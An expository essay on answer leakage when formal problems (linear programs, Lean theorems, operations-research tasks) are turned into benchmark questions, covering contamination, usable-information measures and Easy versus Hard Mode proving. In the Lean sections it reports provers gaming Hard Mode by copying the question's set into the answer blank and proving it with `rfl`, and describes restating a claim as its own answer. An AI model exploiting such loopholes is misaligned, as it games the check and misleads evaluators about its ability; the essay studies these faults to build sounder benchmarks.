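# Answer leakage when formal problems are turned into natural-language questions

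## How a formal problem becomes a question and how the answer can slip in

Answer leakage occurs when a test question for an AI system contains its own answer, or something that makes the answer much easier to reach than the test's builder intended. Tests that begin as mathematics are especially prone to it. The builder computes the answer from a formal specification, an exact mathematical or logical description of the problem, and then rewrites the problem in ordinary prose for a language model to read. Whoever writes that prose can see the mathematics, and sometimes the answer, and can let either slip into the question. A high score may then reflect careful reading more than problem-solving ability.

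### From specification to score

Builders accept this risk because formal problems are easy to mark and to produce in large numbers. *A²utoLPBench* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026) generates linear programs, which are problems of making one linear quantity as large as possible within a set of linear limits. The older collections it compares against, NL4OPT and MAMO, hold 287 and 863 word problems, all written and labelled by hand. Adding to them takes more of that labour, while the generator can keep producing problems without it. It chooses the solution first and then constructs limits and an objective for which that solution is provably the best, so the exact answer is known without solving the problem. Writing up a typical problem costs about $0.0015 in model fees. Builders can also set the difficulty by choosing the problem's size. The language model DeepSeek-V4 solved every problem in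 the four smallest of eight size classes, about 95% in the next three, and 8.3% in the largest, which has 40 variables and 40 limits.

*SATBench* (2025) applies the same idea to Boolean satisfiability, the task of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables satisfies every clause. An exact algorithm determines whether each formula is satisfiable, and extra variables and clauses make the resulting puzzle harder.

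In most such projects, a program produces the specification and computes the answer. A writer, which may be a person, a fixed template or a language model, turns the specification into the question text. The model under test, called the solver, sees only that text. A checker then compares the solver's reply with the computed answer. Ren and colleagues accept any reply within 1% of the true value.

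The writer of a question can leak its answer, and projects differ in how much they show the writer. The language model that drafts the *A²utoLPBench* problems receives the coefficients but not the solution. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), which tests whether AI agents consult the right evidence, also withholds the correct label from the model that phrases the questions. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) instead show their writer the reference answer so that it can recover requirements that a careless user left out of a request, and they then have to stop it from copying the solution. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026), which concerns questions for pulling facts out of documents, reports that without a filter, between 45% and 65% of the samples in each of four datasets drew at least one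 machine-written question that contained correct answer text word for word.

### One problem, several wordings

Take a linear program small enough to solve by hand:

maximize 3x + 2y
subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

As a story about a bakery, with x for walnut cakes and y for plain ones, it might read:

> A bakery has oven time for at most four cakes this afternoon. It earns $3 on each walnut cake and $2 on each plain cake, and it has walnuts for at most two walnut cakes. It can also bake and sell part of a cake at the same rate. What is the most it can earn?

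The limits enclose a four-sided region of possible plans. A linear program of this kind always reaches its best value at a corner, so there are four candidates for the best plan.

| Walnut cakes | Plain cakes | Earnings | Uses all the oven time | Uses all the walnuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | no | no |
| 2 | 0 | $6 | no | yes |
| 2 | 2 | $10 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 4 | $8 | yes | no |

There is also a short proof that nothing beats $10. Double the oven limit to get 2x + 2y ≤ 8, add the walnut limit x ≤ 2, and the result is 3x + 2y ≤ 10. The backwards recipe of Ren and colleagues runs this proof in reverse. Start from the solution (2,2), and give the oven limit a weight of 2 and the walnut limit a weight of 1. Set each limit at exactly what the solution uses, which yields 4 and 2, and let the weighted sum of the left-hand sides supply the objective, which yields 3x + 2y. (Their published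 settings would never draw this exact case, since they exclude zero coefficients and plain cakes need no walnuts.)

The bakery story is a faithful question, meaning that its text determines the same problem, and so the same answer, as the formal specification. Small changes can break this. Dropping the clause about walnuts changes the answer to $12, from four walnut cakes, and swapping the two prices also gives $12, from four plain ones. Ren and colleagues check their prose by searching it for every coefficient, and all 256 problems in their published sample passed at the first attempt. But the bakery story with swapped prices would also pass, because it still contains all the numbers.

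*OptMATH* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which a language model translates the prose back into a formal model and the item is kept only if the recovered model has the same optimal value. Some changes still pass this test. If the prose says the bakery sells only whole cakes, the problem is different, but the optimal value is still $10. *NLData2Opt* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which language models review whether a reworded problem keeps the same feasible region (the set of permitted plans) as well as the same optimum. However, a faithful question can still leak the answer. A question with the formula printed in it is completely faithful, and is if anything the easiest kind to translate back.

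The story above also uses neutral wording, meaning that it gives everything needed to solve the problem but no step of the solution. If the writer adds that the bakery earns $10 on a well-planned afternoon, the question contains an answer leak, which is text that states the answer or something equivalent to it. An equivalent may not contain the number itself. For example, "twice what it makes from one cake of each kind" also comes to $10, but a search for "10" would miss it. Richter and colleagues measure copying by the share of short character sequences from the answer that appear in the writer's prompt but not in the user's original request. They acknowledge that this measure stays low when the writer rephrases the answer. Sometimes the answer is included on purpose, as in the Easy Mode of theorem-proving tests, where the statement to prove already includes the value that the prover must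 find in Hard Mode.

A structural leak leaves the answer out but reveals the method, formula or problem type that the solver was meant to find. For example, the writer might add, "In other words, the bakery wants to maximize 3x + 2y, where x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2." The solver then no longer has to work out which number belongs to which limit, and that translation is much of what some tests are meant to measure. Giving the formula also prevents most of the errors that Ren and colleagues describe as typical on their problems: transposing the table of coefficients, recording an "at most" as an "at least", or dropping a limit altogether.

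The sentence "The best plan uses up all the oven time and all the walnuts" also gives away part of the answer, though less obviously, because it contains no formula or sum of money. Only one row of the table fits it, so it reduces the four candidate corners to one. The solver then only has to solve x + y = 4 and x = 2 and calculate the earnings, without comparing corners. A writer could easily add such a sentence in good faith, for colour. It would always be true of the problems generated by Ren and colleagues, because the generator sets every limit at exactly what the solution uses. A solver that had learned this pattern from many problems would not need the sentence. The pattern would then be a statistical cue, a regularity across a set of questions that predicts answers without any solving.

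### Leaks and contamination

Researchers also use "leak" for contamination, a different fault in which the solver has seen the test question or its answer in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) documents a severe case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Given a few solved examples and one test question, the model answered and then wrote out more questions from the same test set, with answers, none of which appeared in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, in this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every reproduced item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of four models.

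Contamination depends on a solver's training history, so it varies from model to model and can be eliminated by using fresh questions. A leak is in the text of the question, so every solver is exposed to it, and fresh questions can still contain it. If a generator's template for bakery problems mentions that the oven time and the walnuts both run out, every new problem made from that template will contain the leak. Ren and colleagues can guarantee that problems drawn after a model's training cutoff were not in its training data, but that guarantee does not cover how the problems are worded.

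### Why a leak is work, not information

A leak can't be defined as information about the answer, because a faithful question already contains all the information needed to determine its answer. For example, if a question specifies four cakes, at most two of them walnut, and prices of $3 and $2, those details determine the answer of $10 as fully as stating it would.

Philosophers know a general form of this puzzle. On the standard account of information, as described in *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2009), the conclusion of a valid argument adds no information to its premises, yet mathematicians plainly learn something when they prove a theorem. D'Agostino and Floridi respond by grading deductions by the reasoning they require. They define a sequence of logics, each of which a computer can handle in reasonable time but with more computation than the one before,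 and they count only reasoning in the first logic as uninformative.

Logical redundancy comes closer to defining leakage, but it is still too broad. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) generates logic puzzles hidden in bundles of invented documents and proves, for every clue, that deleting it would allow a second solution. The sentence about using up the oven time and the walnuts would fail this kind of test, because the bakery problem has the same answer without it. But a second mention of the price of a plain cake would also fail, even though it doesn't help anyone find the answer.

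Unlike the repeated price, the leaking sentence saves the solver some work. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) drew this distinction early in cryptography. It proposed that a message conveys knowledge when it transmits the result of a computation that the recipient could not have carried out. A string of random bits is full of information but conveys no knowledge, because the recipient could have produced one by tossing coins. The recipient in this definition, however, is any machine that runs in polynomial time, roughly one that finishes in a practical number of steps, and such a machine can solve linear programs. Under this definition, even "$10" would convey no knowledge. A language model is weaker and more erratic than such a machine, so a definition of leaks has to refer to the particular solver.

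Take a solver s, a question q, and a neutral wording q₀ of the same problem, both of them faithful. The size of the leak for that solver is

leak = P(s solves q) − P(s solves q₀),

the rise in its chance of success over neutral wording. The average of this quantity over a whole test is the inflation of the solver's score. Consider a solver that finds the four corners of the bakery problem correctly and then guesses among them. In neutral wording it succeeds one time in four. Once it reads that the best plan uses up both the oven time and the walnuts it always succeeds, so the sentence is worth 75 percentage points. A solver that prices all four corners gets the problem right either way, and for that solver the same sentence is worth nothing. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026) has a definition in the same spirit, for systems that ask questions to clear up an ambiguous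 task: leakage is the system's score with the actual responder minus its score with a reference responder.

The theory behind such comparisons comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Claude Shannon's classical measure of information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, an encrypted message reveals as much as the plain text, since unlimited computation can break the code. Xu and colleagues instead fix a family V of predictors that the observer is able to run, and define the usable information that a text X holds about an answer Y as

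I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Each H is the average surprise of the best predictor in the family, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. The first term is measured without the text and the second with it, so the difference is how much the text helps a reader of that kind. If V contains every possible function, the measure becomes Shannon's. For any narrower family, computation can create usable information, which Shannon's theory rules out. Decrypting a message does this. A writer does it on a smaller scale by working out one step of the bakery problem and putting it in the story.

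Leaks call for one refinement, since the question is what a sentence adds to a text that already suffices. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, supply it with a measure of what a source R contributes beyond a baseline B:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

Here B is the neutral wording and R is the extra sentence. If the corner-guessing solver is the best in the family, it gives the right answer a probability of 1/4 before the extra sentence (a surprise of 2 bits) and 1 afterwards (a surprise of zero), so the sentence is worth 2 bits to that solver. Shannon's measure would give the sentence a value of zero, because the neutral wording already determines the answer. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) uses the same kind of quantity to measure difficulty, so that questions are harder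 for a model when they hold less information it can use, and adds a version that scores single questions. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to training data, with a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from them.

Xu and colleagues require that a predictor always be able to ignore its input, which guarantees that extra text never hurts. Real models have no such guarantee. Eisner posed the same puzzles with and without a stated question, which is a milder intervention than a leak but cleanly tests the effect of one added piece of text. Stating the question raised most models' success rates by 9 to 37 percentage points, but it made no measurable difference to Grok-4.6 and lowered GPT-6 Sol's success rate by 14 points. The effect of a leak therefore depends on the solver, and a leak may occasionally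 lower success.

The definition also depends heavily on q₀, and neutral wordings are not all equally easy. On problems with 40 variables and 40 limits, Ren and colleagues found that MiMo-V2.5 solved about 92% of the problems it had put into prose itself, while DeepSeek-V4 solved 8.3% of the same problems. On a batch that DeepSeek-V4 had written, all four solvers in the comparison scored zero. They identify layout as one source of difficulty. Some drafts give each limit's total beside its row of coefficients, which is harder to parse at this size, while others list the totals at the end. Such large differences could easily hide the effect of a leak, so a fair comparison has to keep everything except the leaking text the same.

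An incomplete baseline also misleads, because restoring a missing requirement can raise scores greatly without leaking anything. Richter and colleagues report that leaving requirements out of a prompt cut performance by up to 95.3%. This is why the definition requires both wordings to be faithful.

Even with a sound baseline, someone has to decide what work the solver should do. If the bakery problem includes the formula, it no longer tests whether the solver can turn a story into mathematics, but it still tests optimization. Some builders think a question needs to hide only the final answer, while others want to hide the mathematical structure too. A third view is that the question should state the mathematics openly and test what the solver can do with it.

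## The view that only the final answer must be hidden

On the narrowest of the three views, a test question must not give the answer that the original contest problem asks for, such as a number, a set or a yes or no, but may give anything else. This is the simplest way to decide what work to leave to the solver. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to mathematical contests, saying that an AI system should have to work out any quantity that a human competitor has to work out. In the bakery problem, the rule forbids "$10" or any equivalent but permits the formula 3x + 2y.

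Hiding only the final answer gives human and machine scores the same meaning, at least as far as the answer goes, because both humans and machines had to find it. The builder also doesn't need a theory of which steps in a solution are hard, which is an advantage because the hard steps differ from solver to solver.

Checking takes little time or money because the reviewer knows in advance what to look for. ArXivMath, a regularly renewed set of questions drawn from new research papers, uses a language model to check, among other things, whether a question reveals or hints at its answer. A person then reviews each candidate. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Benchmarks* that an edition takes about $100 in model fees and one day of human work.

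### An answer inside a theorem

The rule applies most clearly to formal theorem proving. There the translation goes the other way, from a prose problem to a formal statement, but the leak is the same. Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes a theorem and its proof, and the software checks every step. Lean accepts the word `sorry` as a temporary placeholder for anything missing.

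A problem from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for all real numbers x that satisfy √(3−x) − √(x+1) > 1/2. This request asserts nothing, so it is not yet a theorem. The usual remedy is to solve the problem first and then ask for a proof that the solution is right:

```
theorem one_placeholder :
    {x : ℝ | -1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 3 ∧
      Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1) > 1 / 2}
    = Set.Ico (-1) (1 - Real.sqrt 31 / 8) := by
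  sorry
```

`Set.Ico` denotes the numbers from the first value up to, but not including, the second. The limits −1 and 3 are necessary because Lean treats the square root of a negative number as zero, which would otherwise let in false solutions such as −5. The single `sorry` stands for the proof. Liu and colleagues call this arrangement Easy Mode. In Hard Mode the answer is a placeholder as well:

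```
def answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem two_placeholders :
    {x : ℝ | -1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 3 ∧
      Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1) > 1 / 2}
    = answer := by
  sorry
```

A contestant might begin by noticing that the left-hand side of the inequality falls steadily from 2 at x = −1 to −2 at x = 3. The solutions therefore run from −1 up to the point where the left-hand side equals 1/2. The contestant can find that point by writing √(3−x) = 1/2 + √(x+1) and squaring both sides, which simplifies to 7/4 − 2x = √(x+1). Squaring again gives 64x² − 128x + 33 = 0, whose roots are 1 ± √31/8. The larger root, about 1.70, is rejected because it makes 7/4 − 2x negative, and a square root can't be negative. The smaller root, about 0.30, is the boundary, so the solution is −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8.

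In Easy Mode, the solver can skip most of this work. At x = 1 − √31/8, the two square roots are (√31 + 1)/4 and (√31 − 1)/4, which differ by exactly 1/2. The solver can check this and note that the left-hand side is decreasing, without forming the quadratic or rejecting the false root.

### Where the two settings came from

Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced separating the answer from the theorem in *PutnamBench*, a collection of 640 problems from the Putnam Competition, a hard contest for North American undergraduates. About 60% of Putnam problems ask for a solution as well as a proof. Earlier collections, such as miniF2F, wrote the solution into the statement, and Tsoukalas and colleagues objected that finding the solution can be most of the difficulty. They kept it outside the theorem, so a tester can either supply it or leave the solver to find it.

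One of their examples, Putnam 1988 B1, shows how much can depend on finding the right object. The task is to prove that, for any integers a and b of at least 2, there are positive integers x, y and z such that ab = xy + xz + yz + 1. Choosing x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 leaves only routine algebra, which Lean's automated tools can finish. The formal statement doesn't give these values, so the prover has to find them. GPT-4 did so on the first of ten attempts, and this was the only one of the 640 Lean problems it solved.

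These first tests gave the models the answer to each problem that had a separate one. In *PutnamBench*, a discussion thread on the Lean community's chat server, Tsoukalas (2024) explained that the team wrote the correct answers into the statements before running the models, and knew of no system that tried to both find an answer and prove it. Liu and colleagues say their 2026 results are the first public ones with the answers withheld.

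*CombiBench* also offers both settings. It contains 100 combinatorics problems, 45 of which have an answer to find. Testers often avoid the harder setting. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports solving 12 of 77 problems with the answers embedded, on the grounds that this concentrates the test on proof writing, and it leaves out problems with more than one placeholder. *VERITAS* (2026) uses only the 55 problems that ask just for a proof.

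### Discovering the answer, then proving it

Liu and colleagues also had Lean experts write Hard Mode versions of two older tests, miniF2F, whose test set contains 244 school and contest problems, and FIMO, which contains 149 problems from Olympiad shortlists. Two experts independently annotated each problem. In the new versions, 70 FIMO problems and either 194 or 197 miniF2F problems have a hidden answer (the paper gives both figures for miniF2F). The others ask only for a proof.

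The experts also repaired about 15 statements in miniF2F and 20 in FIMO that did not match the original problems. The most common fault was that a statement about a maximum or minimum required a proof of the bound, but not a proof that the quantity ever reaches it. Similarly, the miniF2F version of the square-root inequality requires a proof that every solution lies in the interval, but not that every number in the interval is a solution. These incomplete statements are tolerable when the answer is given, but they would be worthless if it were left blank, because a solver could fill in an interval that is far too wide, such as everything from −1 to 3, and prove the statement immediately.

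Liu and colleagues' system, also called Discover and Prove, splits the work between two models. GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model, solves the problem in prose, then checks and corrects its solution for up to 30 rounds. It then writes its answer into the first placeholder, which turns the Hard Mode statement into an Easy Mode one. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised in Lean proofs, gets 32 attempts to prove the theorem. It receives the answer but not the reasoning.

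The table shows how many problems Goedel-Prover-V2 solved in each arrangement. In the one-step arrangement, a language model has to find the answer and rewrite the statement at the same time.

| What the prover receives | miniF2F (244) | PutnamBench (660) | CombiBench (100) | FIMO (149) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy Mode statement | 215 | 43 | 10 | 4 |
| Hard Mode statement, not rewritten | 57 | 23 | 9 | 3 |
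| Statement rewritten in one step | 38 | 19 | 9 | 3 |
| Two-stage system, with self-checking | 201 | 36 | 9 | 3 |
| Two-stage system, without self-checking | 204 | 32 | 10 | 3 |

The Hard Mode totals include problems with no answer to hide. Of the 36 PutnamBench problems that the two-stage system solved, 17 require only a proof, which leaves 19 with a hidden answer. Only 2 of the 10 CombiBench problems it solved had a hidden answer, and none of the FIMO problems did. Liu and colleagues present the CombiBench result as an advance on the earlier Kimina-Prover Preview, which solved 8 problems in the same number of attempts. But Goedel-Prover-V2 also solves 10 in Easy Mode, so the gain probably comes more from a better prover than from better discovery.

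The language model was much better at finding answers than the prover was at proving them. With self-checking, it found 293 of the 340 hidden PutnamBench answers (86%), and without it, 265 (78%). It found 32 of 45 on CombiBench, 43 of 70 on FIMO, and all of them on miniF2F. Self-checking mostly caught small mistakes. On FIMO, it reduced failures caused by minor calculation errors from nine to four. It didn't help with three CombiBench problems that the model had misunderstood, including one to which the model had added an operation.

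These results weaken the argument that finding the answer is the main difficulty, at least for this pair of models, which found 293 Putnam answers and proved 19. However, a correct answer demands much less than a proof. A solver can sometimes guess the answer from small cases, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models' training data may have included some of the test problems. The relative difficulty of the two steps also depends on the models used. With much smaller models in both roles, the total fell from 36 to 5 on PutnamBench and from 201 to 107 on miniF2F. A stronger pair, GPT-5 and the Aristotle prover, solved three of five sampled PutnamBench problems and all five from miniF2F.

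### Eleven problems or 158

Goedel-Prover-V2 solves 215 miniF2F problems when it has the answers, compared with 57 from the Hard Mode statements alone and 204 in the best two-stage result. Supplying the answers adds either 158 problems or 11, depending on which comparison is right.

The larger figure comes from comparing one solver with itself, as the definition of inflation requires, but the two conditions differ in more than whether the answer is present. Provers train on statements with one placeholder, and Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the unfamiliar format. The problems that ask only for a proof allow an estimate of how complete the collapse was. The two-stage system, which uses the same prover, solved 33 of them in each of its runs. If the prover alone also solved 33, it solved only about 24 of the nearly 200 problems with a hidden answer. Many of those are school exercises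 with short numerical answers, so a model able to prove 215 of these theorems seems unlikely to find so few of the answers. The unfamiliar format therefore probably accounts for much of the 158.

The smaller figure avoids the format problem, since the prover always receives a statement with one placeholder, but it relies on a second model to find the hidden answers. That model found every miniF2F answer, so the prover was in effect working with correct answers in both conditions, and hiding them probably did not cause the loss of 11 problems. The experts had reworded and sometimes strengthened the statements, and the language model may have made mistakes when copying answers into Lean. Chance also affects the total, which rose by three when self-checking was turned off, even though this could not have improved a perfect record on the answers.

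For the two models together, the inflation on miniF2F is close to zero. For the prover alone, it could be anything up to 158, and narrowing that range would require a prover trained on statements with two placeholders. On PutnamBench, where the language model missed 47 answers, the same two comparisons give 20 problems and 7. The CombiBench results reveal little about inflation because the benchmark is too hard for these provers. Kimina-Prover Preview solves 8 problems in both modes.

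Newer systems have overtaken these provers. In March 2025, Tsoukalas reported that the best entry on the PutnamBench leaderboard had solved 8 of 657 problems. The *PutnamBench* website now lists 672 problems in Lean, and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system had solved all of them by August 25, 2026, at an average cost of about $74 each. The company does not specify whether the system received the answers. On Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), another test of formally checked proofs, four models were tied at 100% on October 29. The best result for a language model on *CombiBench* is 48%, though the abstract does not give the setting. An open model from 2025 could already find 86% of the hidden Putnam answers, so hiding them would probably lower the scores of today's best systems only slightly.

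### Answers that restate the question

Hiding the answer creates a loophole that Easy Mode doesn't have. In the two-placeholder version of the inequality, `answer` can be any set of real numbers, so a solver may define it like this:

```
def answer : Set ℝ :=
  {x : ℝ | -1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 3 ∧
    Real.sqrt (3 - x) - Real.sqrt (x + 1) > 1 / 2}
```

The theorem then reduces to a set being equal to itself, which Lean accepts with the one-word proof `rfl` (reflexivity). On paper, this would be like answering "Which x satisfy the inequality?" with "Those that satisfy the inequality."

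Liu and colleagues often saw such proofs when a model worked on the full Hard Mode statement. In their example, an algebra problem from a 2009 Olympiad shortlist, the prover copied the set from the theorem into the blank and finished with `rfl`. They checked the results for the unrewritten and one-step arrangements by hand and excluded these proofs, so the 57 and 23 in the table count only genuine solutions. In the two-stage system, the prover never gets a blank it could exploit. The language model that fills the blank gets the Lean statement and could in principle copy from it, but it is instructed to transcribe the answer it has already reached in prose.

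Lean users noticed the problem on the day PutnamBench came out. In Tsoukalas's thread, Adam Topaz pointed out that if a problem asks whether a claim is true, a solver can submit the claim itself as the answer. For example, if the answer is defined as the Riemann hypothesis, which was then still open, a one-line proof shows that the hypothesis holds exactly when the answer does. Mario Carneiro argued that the checker has to inspect the answer as written and accept only the literal "True" or "False", not an expression that turns out to equal one of them. With that restriction, a proof that the Riemann hypothesis matched the submitted answer would settle the hypothesis.

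A similar restriction could work for numbers if the builder lists the permitted symbols, but sets and functions are harder. Putnam 2008 B5 asks for all continuously differentiable functions that send every rational number to a rational number with the same denominator. The answer is the functions x + n and −x + n, where n is any integer. In Lean, this answer is a set defined by a description, and a reply that only restates the question can take the same form. Tsoukalas acknowledged that it was unclear which expressions should count as an acceptable closed form. Checking the reply against an answer key doesn't solve this, because the restated set equals the correct one, and proving that they are equal is the original problem. Someone therefore has to judge whether the reply counts as an answer, so the marking loses some of the automation that made formal problems attractive.

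### What else a contestant has to find

The rule is also harder to apply than it looks when a statement contains part of an answer. One miniF2F problem takes the positive number x for which 2x² = 4x + 9, writes it in simplest form as (a + √b)/c, and asks for a + b + c. The simplest form is (2 + √22)/2, so the answer is 26. The original Lean statement contained both 26 and the condition c = 2. A contestant has to find c as well, so both should be removed. But without c = 2, the Lean statement no longer determines a single answer, because (4 + √88)/4 describes the same x and gives a total of 96.

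Liu and colleagues replaced c = 2 with two conditions meant to capture "simplest form": b has no repeated prime factor, and a and c have no common factor. As printed in their paper, the repaired statement is contradictory, because writing x with such a b requires a = 2 and c = 2, which share the factor 2. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a solver could put any number in the blank and still prove the theorem. A reviewer can easily see that the 26 is gone, but needs some algebra to see that the new statement no longer describes the problem.

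Faults like these are common in formal benchmarks, whether or not the benchmarks hide the answer. *Aleph prover* reports that its system found errors in 28 PutnamBench statements by comparing the Lean with the English, and that the benchmark's maintainers accepted the corrections. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports "significant formalization issues" in CombiBench. Hiding an answer adds to the risk, because the writer must restate the problem so that only the right answer fits.

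Liu and colleagues' standard goes beyond hiding the final answer, because they also object to formal statements that add premises human contestants don't have. In *TheoremBench*, Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026) measured how much such premises can help. They posed classical theorems in Lean with and without supporting results as assumptions, and allowed 64 attempts at each version. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 5.3% of the theorems without the assumptions and 26.3% with them. A smaller version of Goedel-Prover-V2 rose from 5.3% to 12.3%, and a distilled Kimina-Prover from 5.3% to 7.0%, while an older Goedel prover without step-by-step reasoning stayed at 3.5%.

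Both versions stated the theorem in full, so neither had a final answer to hide. Under a rule that protects only the final answer, they would count as equally hard, although one prover did five times as well on the second. The rule would also allow a specification that reveals how to write a program, as long as it leaves out the finished code.

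## The view that the mathematical structure must be hidden too

Some test builders want the question to hide the problem's mathematical structure as well as its answer. In many practical tasks, the hard part is recognizing what kind of problem a situation presents, and solvers don't have to do that if the text names the variables, the formula or the algorithm.

Suppose someone wants to divide their friends among as few birthday parties as possible, without putting a former couple at the same one. This is a graph colouring problem. Each friend is a point, a line joins each pair of exes, and each colour is a party. The task is to colour the points with as few colours as possible so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A solver given the party version has to recognise the graph problem before it can use a known method, a step that the wording "colour this graph" removes.

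The example comes from *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025), which presents the same instances of three classic problems in textbook terms and in everyday "costumes". GPT-4o either reasoned to a solution or wrote code that passed the problem to an exact solver. The table shows how often it found the best solution.

| Problem | Reasoning, textbook | Reasoning, everyday | Code, textbook | Code, everyday |
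|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 60.7% | 54.2% | 56.0% | 12.2% |
| Packing a knapsack | 48.0% | 46.2% | 89.3% | 81.8% |
| Shortest round trip | 31.3% | 29.6% | 86.0% | 48.9% |

GPT-4o did only slightly worse with the everyday wording when it reasoned to the answer itself. On two of the problems, it did much worse when it only had to express the problem mathematically and leave the solving to other software, which is where recognition should matter most. The pattern is not general. When Llama 3.1 wrote code, it did about 21 points better on graph colouring in everyday wording. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, showed no systematic drop, although they lost more than 20 points on some costumes. A costume also replaces the whole text, so these differences don't isolate the effect of naming the problem.

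### Prose without formulas

*FrontierOR* (2026) applies this view to industrial planning problems such as routing vehicles and scheduling power plants. Each of its 180 tasks comes from a published paper, and the solver has to write a program that handles large cases quickly. A typical large case has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints.

For each paper, Claude Opus 4.6 first extracts the mathematical formulation. It uses the formulation to build a data format, a program that solves the problem with the commercial optimization software Gurobi, and a checker that tests whether a proposed solution breaks any constraint. It then writes the question text from the paper, the formulation and the data formats.

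That text must be continuous prose, with no formulas, headings or numbered lists. A condition such as Σᵢ xᵢⱼₜ ≤ 1 becomes "each machine serves at most one product per period". Phrases like "the company must decide" replace terms such as "decision variable" and "objective function". The text must also leave out obvious facts, such as that nobody can ship a negative quantity, unless the reader needs them and could not infer them. The bakery story would meet these rules almost unchanged. GT-HarmBench, a benchmark based on game theory, similarly bans game-theory terms.

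Hiding the formulation risks leaving something out. Fifteen operations researchers therefore spent three weeks comparing the tasks with the original papers, each reviewing about 12. They checked, among other things, that the prose expressed every element of the formulation completely and unambiguously. Tasks needed two or three rounds of repair on average.

The solver receives the prose and the input and output formats. The builders withhold the formulation, the test data, the Gurobi program and its solutions, the checker, and any guidance on algorithms. A case counts as a success only if the solver's program finds a feasible solution at most 1% worse than Gurobi's, in no more time than Gurobi took. Claude Fable 5, the best of twelve models, succeeded on 39% of cases in one attempt, and LLaMA-4-Maverick on 4%. On a subset of 50 hard tasks, repeated revision with feedback raised the success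 rate from 51% to 78%.

One of the tasks, packing items into as few bins as possible, shows how much an algorithmic hint could give away. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a program that decides directly how many items of each type go into each bin, and it took 306 seconds to reach 53 bins on one large case. GPT-5.6-Sol built its program around packing patterns, which are combinations of items that fit in one bin, and generated new patterns only when they could improve the plan. That program also reached 53 bins, in under 7 seconds. Gurobi took 162 seconds, so only the second program succeeded. A remark that the company "thinks in terms of ways to fill a bin" would point straight to the faster method, even though it contains no formula or answer.

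### Putting the formulas back

Since Claude wrote the descriptions, Claude models might find them easier to work from. The *FrontierOR* team tested this by taking 20 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 had done well, replacing the descriptions with ones written by OpenAI's Codex, and running Opus again. The share of programs that ran rose by 5 percentage points, the share with permitted solutions by 1, and the share with good solutions by 2, but the main score fell by 5. The team sees no consistent decline. This is weak evidence either way, because the test covers one model and tasks chosen for high scores will tend to score a little lower on a second run even with the same text. The test also doesn't measure the effect of hiding the mathematical structure, since it only compares descriptions by two writers.

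The team tested that comparison separately. It gave five strong models 50 of the tasks with the full mathematical formulation added to the prose.

| Model | Success with prose only | Success with prose and formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 34% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 28% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 26% | 23% |
| Average | 29% | 28% |

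On average, printing the formulas did not raise scores, so leaving them in this benchmark would probably inflate its scores very little. The results for single models are less certain. Each model wrote one program per task, and that program was tested on all five large cases, so two or three programs could account for all of Opus's loss. Fable 5's gain of 9 points is larger, but the team gives no margin of error for it.

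There are at least two explanations for the flat average. The prose may convey the formulation so completely that the symbols add nothing, or the models may understand the problem either way and then fail to design a fast algorithm. Under either explanation, hiding the formulas adds little to the difficulty. However, the team deliberately chose tasks whose formulations contain no algorithmic hints, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the text revealed a method, as in the bin-packing example.

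A solver may also know the method already. Given only the title of each source paper, Claude Fable 5 produced accurate details of the paper's own algorithm for 103 of the 180 tasks. No rule about wording can remove this form of contamination. But this contamination doesn't seem to explain Fable 5's lead, since leaving out those 103 tasks raised its score from 39% to 42%.

### Specifications that contain the program

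In a programming test, the structure to hide is usually the algorithm. MBPP, a popular set of basic Python problems, used to ask for functions that find text "using regex", a notation for text patterns, or that sort "using heap queue", a data structure. *One-to-many testing for code generation from (just) natural language* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2024) removed such instructions because MBPP's tests never checked whether a program had followed them, not to stop leaks. With the new wording, the share of problems solved changed only slightly for GPT-4 Turbo (from 66% to 64%) and the small model phi (from 58% to 60%), but GPT-4o fell from 76% to 68%. Uniyal and colleagues attribute the average drop to models having memorised the old phrasing. But they removed the method names and paraphrased the text at the same time, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change mattered.

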